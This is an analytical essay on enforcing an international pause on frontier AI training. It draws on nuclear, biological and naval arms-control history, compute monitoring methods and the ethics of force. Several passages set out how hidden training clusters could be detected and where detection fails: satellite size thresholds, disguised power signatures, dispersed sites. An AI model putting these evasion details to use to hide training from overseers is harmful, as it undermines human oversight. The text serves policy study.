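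In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir accepts arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels. He rejects it as a model for enforcement because the data, algorithms and talent behind AI are spread around the world. He would give up on a pause and seek rules that benefit each state whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. He probably underrates how much advanced training depends on large data centres. Human control would also be hard to maintain if automated weapons won battles by reacting faster than people.

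### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country then had. The offer began with a report by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspectors alone could not stop governments from misusing nuclear plants, so it proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Governments would operate power stations under licence.

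The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. A government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant, which would warn everyone else. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Hatz notes that some researchers have revived the idea of international control for AI.

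President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had changed the plan so that private companies would do the mining and refining, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment.

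The order of the steps caused as much trouble as the punishments. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium at the start, but the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that it was being asked to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue.

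Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that every country destroy its atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to take the main risk first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

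Baruch made the veto his main issue, but several critics thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. By the same reasoning, MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence lets any member attack without prior approval. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

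Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington could also have revealed targets to American bombers. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and had little reason to hurry. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and that Stalin understood Truman would not do so either.

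Some people wanted to force the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum threatening to drop American atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities if Moscow refused. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted Washington to threaten war. These proposals may be the closest historical parallels to Yudkowsky's, but no American government adopted them.

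The American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of the Soviet facilities were. They expected Soviet troops to overrun much of Europe if war came, and the American public was tired of fighting. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than American officials had expected.

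The lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw for AI is that fear of a technology can quickly turn an extreme proposal into official policy, but that support for it may be shallow. Baruch backed international control only on terms that required few concessions from the United States, and lost interest when Moscow refused them. Zaidi and Dafoe also think a deal would have been easier to reach if the two countries had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the superpowers were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so they could stop the same work on the same day. But if Washington designed a pause to preserve its lead, it would repeat one of Baruch's mistakes.

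### How the bomb became hard to give up

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* builds on Nathan Sears's theory to explain why governments developed the bomb and have kept it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. Many leading scientists thought it did, Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments relied on the bomb for their defence, and abolishing it would have been difficult. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it may do.

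The bomb also lasted because many people believe it makes major wars less frequent, even though it would make them far more destructive. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* argues that this is a bad trade-off in the long run because deterrence will eventually fail. But each generation enjoys the benefits and leaves most of the risk to later ones. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizeable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems.

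Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, finds a similar difficulty in making international rules for technology in general. When a technology is new, countries are unsure what they stand to gain or lose, so they struggle to agree on anything ambitious. Agreement should become easier as they learn more, but by then their economies may depend on the technology.

AI seems to be going the same way. Experts still disagree about whether it could cause human extinction, while companies and armed forces rely on it more each year. But disagreement may not be why control of the bomb failed. Even if Stalin had accepted that the bomb endangered humanity, he might have built one anyway because the Americans already had it.

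### The nuclear test moratorium

The superpowers suspended nuclear testing for almost three years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). People around the world feared radioactive fallout, and President Eisenhower also worried that foreigners saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his nuclear weapons officials and the Pentagon wanted to continue testing to stay ahead.

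In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They thought 170 monitoring posts could identify 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed to test more weapons before that date. AI developers might similarly speed up their work before a cap.

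The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958), the president said this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would not resume for the time being. His patience worked, and the Soviet tests stopped. A year later he extended the suspension by two months against the Defense Department's wishes, Time reported. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959), he declared the country free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. American laboratories continued to develop weapons throughout the suspension.

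On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. The end of the moratorium did not lead to war. The moratorium had not banned preparations for testing, so a government that planned to resume could get ready while the other side waited. A pause that covered only the training of AI models would have the same weakness, because a company could spend the time collecting chips and improving its methods.

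Negotiations for a permanent ban stalled over inspections. American officials first wanted about 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three, and later withdrew that offer. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In 1963 the three governments solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect without visiting each other's territory.

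The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers continued to develop new weapons through underground tests. France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention banned research and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was in breach of the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975.

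In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and described how large the programme was.

The United States and Britain protested privately to Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme in May 1990, and the programme's own officials helped draft the denial. According to the University of Maryland (2013), the deputy foreign minister who received the draft told the scientist delivering it, "I know that none of what is written here is true." The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the programme as continuing under Russia at least into the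 1990s.

The Biological Weapons Convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Washington and London also kept quiet because they were negotiating the end of the Cold War with Mikhail Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him. They could be patient because they had nuclear weapons and the Soviet biological weapons programme had not given Moscow control over either country. A government that discovered another state's secret superintelligence project might not feel as safe.

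Scientists can sometimes pause research without government enforcement. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety guidelines. But the pause lasted only months, and few companies had money at stake. Meanwhile, the Soviet weapons programme was starting to use the same techniques in secret.

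### Limits on German arms and on navies

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers after the First World War and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or submarines. Germany accepted because the victors threatened to resume the war. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and found many breaches, although German officials obstructed them. The German army also secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and a British newspaper exposed part of this cooperation in 1926.

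For a time the Allies put real pressure on Germany to comply. They were due to withdraw their troops from Cologne in January 1925 but stayed for about another year, partly because of German breaches. The pressure worked because Germany was weak and Allied soldiers were already in the country. French and Belgian troops had also occupied the Ruhr in 1923, but mainly because Germany had fallen behind on reparations.

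By 1935 Hitler felt strong enough to announce conscription and an air force. Three months later Britain agreed to let him build a navy 35 per cent the size of its own. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, France did not use force to remove them. Britain and France went to war in 1939 because Germany invaded Poland. Their experience suggests that a ban is easiest to enforce while the violator is still weak, which is also when its breaches look too small to fight over.

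In 1922 the main naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) voluntarily agreed to scrap many of their battleships and limit new ones, because none wanted to pay for another arms race. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. The agreement had no inspectors. Battleships are hard to hide, but governments could still lie about a ship's weight, and Italy built cruisers well above the limit.

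In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it then built battleships almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The other powers built more ships too, and none attacked Japan for leaving. But the arms race that followed made war more tempting for Japan. In 1940 Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the American navy, and Japanese naval leaders knew that their chances of winning a war would get worse each year. This was one reason they were willing to attack the United States in 1941.

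*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight treaties or groups of treaties, including the naval agreement. None sets conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most specify only how an unhappy member may leave. Finke suggests that a cap on AI training should run for a fixed term, with a new organisation set up at the start. When the term ended, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue.

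Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a major data centre has been built. Finke wants the notice period to be short so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice. A short period makes it easier for a worried government to join, but if a great power announced that it was leaving, its rivals would have only a few months to negotiate before deciding what to do.

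### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without the bomb promised not to get one and accepted inspections. In return, they were promised help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the treaty and its inspectors as one model for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training.

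The inspections may be easier to copy than the political bargain. According to a study that Hatz discusses, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The superpowers did not have to give up their own weapons. A worldwide AI pause would require the United States and China to stop work they consider vital, which makes it more like the Baruch Plan. A treaty that stopped everyone except those two would be closer to the nuclear bargain, but they would still be racing each other.

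Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration, but they missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until after the Gulf War. An exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but neither that nor sanctions have made North Korea disarm.

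India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by building nuclear weapons. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after they tested bombs in 1998, but lifted most of the sanctions within a few years because it wanted their help on other matters. A large country that stayed outside an AI pause might expect similar treatment, unless other governments thought its work put them in immediate danger.

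### Whether any state fought to enforce a ban

No state appears to have gone to war chiefly to enforce an arms limit or a ban on a strategic technology against a great power. The wars against Iraq and Iran were partly about nuclear weapons, but neither country had any.

| Ban or limit | Who wanted it | How breaches came to light | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German arms, 1919 | The victors | Inspectors and the press, then Hitler's own announcements | Early pressure, later acceptance |
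| Battleships, 1922 | All five naval powers | Foreign observers; Japan left openly | The others built more ships |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three governments, under public pressure | Monitoring and open announcement | The United States resumed tests |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Britain, then both superpowers | Mainly defectors | A private protest |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | The superpowers and many other states | Inspectors, spies and exiles | Sanctions; attacks on Iraq and Iran |

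This record may make enforcement look safer than it would be with AI. Great powers usually refused limits on weapons they considered essential, or exempted what they wanted to keep, such as underground tests. The Baruch Plan, which would have restricted such a weapon, never took effect. There is therefore no example of a great power breaking a working ban on something its rivals thought could destroy or dominate them.

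When a great power broke or left an agreement, its rivals often did the same. If China broke an AI pause, the easiest response for the United States would be to restart its own training runs. That would end the pause without a war and appeal to leaders who mainly feared falling behind. Leaders who thought superintelligence would kill everyone could not protect their country by building it too, so they would have a stronger reason to consider force.

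## Whether a breach could be detected and stopped

A government that threatens to enforce a pause must be able to detect a forbidden training run and stop it before it finishes. A country has less reason to obey the pause if it doubts its rival can do both.

### What monitors could see

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), monitors have to check both that known data centres are doing what their owners declare and that nobody is running a large cluster in secret. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, outside sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Monitors could soon start using the sources that rely on people, but a determined state could probably get round those that rely on chips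 and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and factory tracking | Who owns AI chips and where they should be | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment | In use |
| Electricity records | Sites with a heavy load day and night | Utilities use them to find hidden loads; new for AI |
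| Inspections | Whether a known site matches its declaration | Familiar from nuclear treaties; new for AI |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has computed | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Advanced chips are a good place to start monitoring because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think governments could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

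Chips that have already been sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to be unaccounted for. These are probably spread among many small owners, but nobody can rule out a large secret cluster.

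Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building, while smaller sites use the same coolers as hospitals and supermarkets. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state that tries hard might hide a larger site, though they think one with 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide.

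Whether satellites can detect a breach depends on what the pause forbids. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a training run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years and use as much electricity as 26,000 homes. Satellites should detect a run of that size, but MIRI's draft treaty bans runs a thousand times smaller, and 1,000 H100s working at full speed could reach its limit in about 12 days.

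Electricity records could fill much of this gap. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI would leave unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use that much on average, but most use less at night, whereas AI chips run around the clock. In one sample of larger buildings, only 0.8 per cent had a nearly constant load.

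Utilities have made similar searches. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, to find cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. The company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that each farm used about as much electricity as a 16-chip cluster.

Some cases would require site visits as well as records. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would have to visit roughly 30,000 sites a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors visit now. A foreign government can take satellite pictures without the host country's cooperation, but it would need that cooperation to see the records.

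False alarms would be common. Suppose monitors search 900,000 buildings, ten of which contain a forbidden cluster. If they flag all ten but also 1 per cent of the others, their list will have about 9,000 buildings, each with roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a forbidden cluster. In the earlier strike calculation, even a government that feared a loss of 1,000 needed more than a 1.25 per cent chance to justify an attack. Inspectors can use electricity records to decide where to look, but a government that bombed on this evidence alone would almost always hit an innocent business.

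### Inside a known data centre

Inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish training from permitted work, such as answering users' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can often do this, because training usually repeats the same cycle of work many times. The best disguise in the study nearly doubled the computing power needed, and the meter still detected about six in seven runs within a day.

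Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. If doubts remained, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. This would stop a breach without force, but only while the host country let the inspectors in.

Future chips might record their own work, block computation beyond a set limit, or stop working unless regulators renewed a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes such features in its plan for a "pause button", but acknowledges that not all are ready to use. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a national government. Each country would also have to trust that the chip's designer and manufacturer had not left a backdoor.

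Governments could also detect large projects through their spending and staff. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin tracking suspicious spending within a year. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts are capable of contributing to the most advanced AI or chips, few enough for governments to check whether any have joined a secret project.

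Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign a strict agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since much depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. The large Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a defector exposed its scale.

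Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and that monitors need only make cheating risky and expensive enough to deter it. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a growing share of AI research, and slow down when those signs appeared. That could deter a government that hopes to gain a small advantage, but it is less reassuring if a single undetected breach could give one country lasting dominance.

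### The dead zone

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think there is a more basic obstacle than immature technology. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If it is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close examination exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments will then refuse the only inspections thorough enough to be trusted.

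With most technologies, monitors can either tell military from civilian uses easily or carry out inspections without learning much about the country's other military capabilities. They can usually tell a warship from a cargo ship at a distance. A nuclear power station is harder to tell from part of a weapons programme, but an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. The same AI model, however, might plan deliveries or air raids, and an inspection to find out which could reveal algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

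Their argument is strongest against rules on how countries may use AI. A cap on training, by contrast, applies to civilian and military models alike, so an inspector who counts chips does not need to know what a model is for. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on AI development. Baker and colleagues want to protect secrets by analysing sensitive records on secure computers. But when permitted work and forbidden training could happen in the same building, someone has to check the work itself, and the dead zone becomes a problem again.

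### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe want to make AI's military uses easier to recognise, rather than limit AI itself. The superpowers once did this with rockets, though for other reasons. In the 1960s they deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. They later moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space agencies kept launching from above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

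A "cartel" of leading states and AI companies could draw such a line deliberately. It might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or give reasons that people can check. Members would audit one another and withhold advanced military AI from countries that ignored the standards. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members kept India out of sensitive nuclear trade until 2008.

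They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Timber firms seek certification partly because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies accepted the chemical weapons ban because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might accept the cartel's standards to win government contracts. Governments could be harder to bind, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

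Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if any secret lead were short, cheating brought a limited advantage, and the rules did not expose companies' private information. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, the advantage from cheating would be enormous. The cartel would also leave civilian laboratories free to build superintelligence, so it could not replace a pause. It might still prevent some wars by helping a government see that a rival's new data centre was not part of a weapons programme.

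### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

If monitors found a breach and the host country refused to stop it, the remaining options would include force. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone soon landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (The National, 2026). The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in *Clouds of war* (2026), described the strikes as the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

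Amazon divides its regions into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. Several zones failed at once, and the usual safeguards broke down, according to Tech Policy Press. Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the two countries several times during the war. Tom's Hardware reported that repairs would take months and that Amazon was urging customers to move elsewhere, although some services still worked.

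Six months after the first strikes, Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. On 15 September the company announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. By then, most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes permanent losses in both Bahrain and the UAE.

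Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon data centres because the company supported the American military. Iranian state media said American forces used AI hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis. UNIDIR found no public information showing that these particular data centres contributed to military operations. The Intercept (2026) reported that it is also unknown whether the strikes hindered any country's armed forces.

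Lawyers could not settle whether the strikes were legal without knowing who used the buildings. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt must treat it as civilian. Iranian television had suggested that the Guards struck partly to find out what the centres did, which would not be a lawful reason. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) called the attacks likely war crimes.

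Just Security also points out that a data centre is a target only if it is in military use or its owner plans to use it that way, so having trained a military AI model in the past is not enough. A government that wanted to bomb a civilian training run could not easily meet this test.

### Why a training programme is a different target

Iran's strikes showed that drones can put a poorly protected data centre out of action for more than half a year. This is weak evidence that a state could halt a frontier training programme, because Iran was not trying to halt one. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs.

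Cloud services and training runs also recover differently. A cloud region has many customers, and each can move to spare machines elsewhere. A frontier training run may need tens of thousands of closely linked chips, and few other sites could take it over, so a strike might disrupt training more than it disrupted Amazon's customers. But a developer with a saved copy of the model could continue wherever it found enough chips, and a government that thought the work vital could take them from other users.

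Cloud companies plan for storms and power cuts rather than missiles. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to hit far more sites in either country than Iran did in the Gulf. Karl Mueller writes that crippling America's AI industry with physical attacks would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks". UNIDIR adds that companies can run military computing in neutral countries, which could tempt an attacker to widen the war.

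The strikes may have made future breaches harder to detect. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes American plans to spread military computing across more locations instead of relying on a few fixed sites. If AI companies did the same with training, their data centres would be safer from drones but harder for satellites to find.

### How time affects enforcement

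Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs to train a system. The table shows how that number would fall for a system that now takes 100,000 H100s to train in a given time. It compares today's estimated rate of progress, at which algorithmic efficiency triples each year, with the 50 per cent annual improvement Parshall assumes under a treaty like MIRI's.

| Years from now | H100s needed at today's rate | H100s needed at the slower rate |
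|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 8,800 |

At today's rate, it takes just over two years for the cluster to fall below the size that satellites can reliably find. At the slower rate, it takes more than five. Without research limits like those in MIRI's plan, satellites would soon be of little use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before other forms of enforcement. Tracking new chips and watching declared sites should work for longer.

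Progress also limits how long a secret training run is worth continuing, because a later run with better chips and methods will eventually overtake it. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile run at

T = 1 / (h + a + s)

where h, a and s are the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a treaty like MIRI's, he uses rates of 6, 50 and 3 per cent. Converted to continuous growth, these add up to about 0.49, which makes T about two years, and he takes this as the time monitors have to find the run. With hardware improving by 37 per cent a year and algorithms threefold, as they do now, T is less than nine months even if spending does not grow.

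A pause could stop companies from training better downloadable models, because training them also takes large clusters, but inspectors could not recall models that people had already copied. Someone who continued training a downloaded model would also start much closer to a forbidden level of ability than someone training from scratch. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months.

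If open models stay this close behind closed ones, governments that discover a dangerous ability in a closed model may have only months before anyone can download one with the same ability. That strengthens the case for agreeing on limits before such a model exists. Once a developer has published the model, there is less reason to bomb a data centre, because the copies would survive.

Chip-based monitoring is unfinished, which is a reason not to rush into a strict cap. If governments signed one now, they would have to rely mainly on satellites, inspectors, electricity records and informers, and a nervous government might not trust these enough to stop its own work. But waiting has a drawback too, since hidden clusters will be harder to find once developers need fewer chips. Governments could start registering chips and testing inspections before they agree on a cap.

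An attacker might also want to act early, while a forbidden project is still large enough to see, because technical progress reduces the number of chips needed to train a given system. But that progress would also help the victim recover. If rebuilding took two years, then at today's rate of progress the victim would need only a ninth as many chips to train the same system, and could put them in a building that satellites might miss.

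## What would justify exceptional measures and the use of force

A government that could find a forbidden training run and stop it by force would still have to decide whether it was entitled to do so. The founders of securitisation theory explained how leaders create emergencies and advised against it, but did not work out when creating one might be morally acceptable. The security scholar Rita Floyd addressed that question in her 2019 book *The Morality of Security*, which adapts the just war tradition.

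### Floyd's five tests

Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, sets five tests for anyone who wants to take exceptional measures:

1. There is a real threat, with a sufficiently high probability, to the survival or essential character of something.
2. The thing in danger deserves protection. People always do, but a state does only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
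3. Whoever declares the emergency sincerely means to protect what they say is in danger.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, counting only the good named in the justification.
5. The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

The table applies these tests to three measures.

| Test | Export controls on chips | State seizure of a laboratory | Strike on a foreign data centre |
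|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Plausible for weapons; weak if the only loss is a commercial lead | Strong if the laboratory has lost control of a dangerous system | Needs evidence about that particular project |
| Worth protecting | Citizens are; market share is not | The public is | Humanity is; one country's dominance is not |
| Right intention | Doubtful if the government sells exemptions | Absent if officials want to finish the work themselves | Absent if the attacker continues the same work |
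| Proportion | Often met, since the harm is mostly economic | Depends on how long the state keeps control | Very hard to meet against a nuclear power |
| Best chance of success | Can slow a rival but not stop it | Poor if inspectors could do the job | Poor if the target can rebuild, or if inspections are still possible |

Export controls on chips come closest to passing Floyd's tests, but her theory may not apply to them. She wrote it for measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence involved. The law professor Fiona de Londras objected that many counterterrorism rules fall short of that threshold but still do harm, so they need ethical scrutiny too. Floyd accepted the point, which also applies to export controls.

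Seizing a laboratory is clearly an exceptional measure. Suppose a government seized one after a worse version of the Hugging Face break-in, saying it was protecting the public from an uncontrolled system. Under the fourth test, it could not count the military value of the captured models in its favour. Floyd also requires officials who take such measures to limit them to the threat, do as little harm as they can and respect certain human rights. Once the danger has passed, they must end the emergency, ideally in public. A government that kept the laboratory and put its models to military use would break these rules, even if it had been right to step in.

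A strike is the hardest case, but the theory makes it easier to defend than it first appears. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale read the fifth test as ruling out action that would probably fail. Floyd replied that the test requires comparing the action's chances of success with those of gentler options, including doing nothing. A strike with a one-in-five chance of stopping a project could therefore pass if talks, sanctions and inspections would do worse. The fourth test then has to be the main restraint on governments, and a strike that risked nuclear war could pass it only if the danger it was meant to prevent were both enormous and likely.

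A government that passes all five tests is permitted to act but not obliged to. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd argues that a duty normally arises only after less harmful options have been tried and failed. She makes an exception for cases such as incoming missiles, when there is no time to try anything else. No government has yet tried a verified cap on AI training, so none could plausibly claim a duty to bomb a data centre. The ordinary risk management that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend is also largely untried at the international level.

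The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in a crisis would consult a list of principles. Floyd replies that there is usually some time to do so, noting that two weeks passed in Britain between the first instruction to stay at home with coronavirus symptoms and the legal lockdown. Her reply is stronger for AI than for many emergencies, because a large training run takes weeks or months.

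### Where Walzer draws the line

A strike on another country is also an act of war, so it has to meet the older and stricter standards for war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the best-known modern work on the subject, Walzer rejects merely preventive attacks because the soldiers they kill have done nothing threatening and the danger those soldiers represent may never arrive.

Michael Walzer, however, thinks a state may strike before its enemy is about to fire, once it faces a "sufficient threat". By this he means an evident intention to injure, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops on the border, expelled UN forces and closed an international waterway to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had said that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy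 Israel. Walzer thinks Israel was entitled to attack even though, in his view, Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting.

A training run might satisfy the second and third conditions, but it would seldom satisfy the first, because building a more capable model does not show that a company wants to hurt anyone. If the fear is that the model will escape control, its owners would be among the victims.

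Walzer says the military preparations typical of an arms race do not count as a threat unless they break a formal or tacit limit. By this standard, a huge training run is ordinary competition when no pause or other agreement limits it. If two governments had agreed on a cap and one secretly exceeded it, the other would have better grounds for alarm, though it would still need evidence of hostile intent.

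### The case for acting earlier

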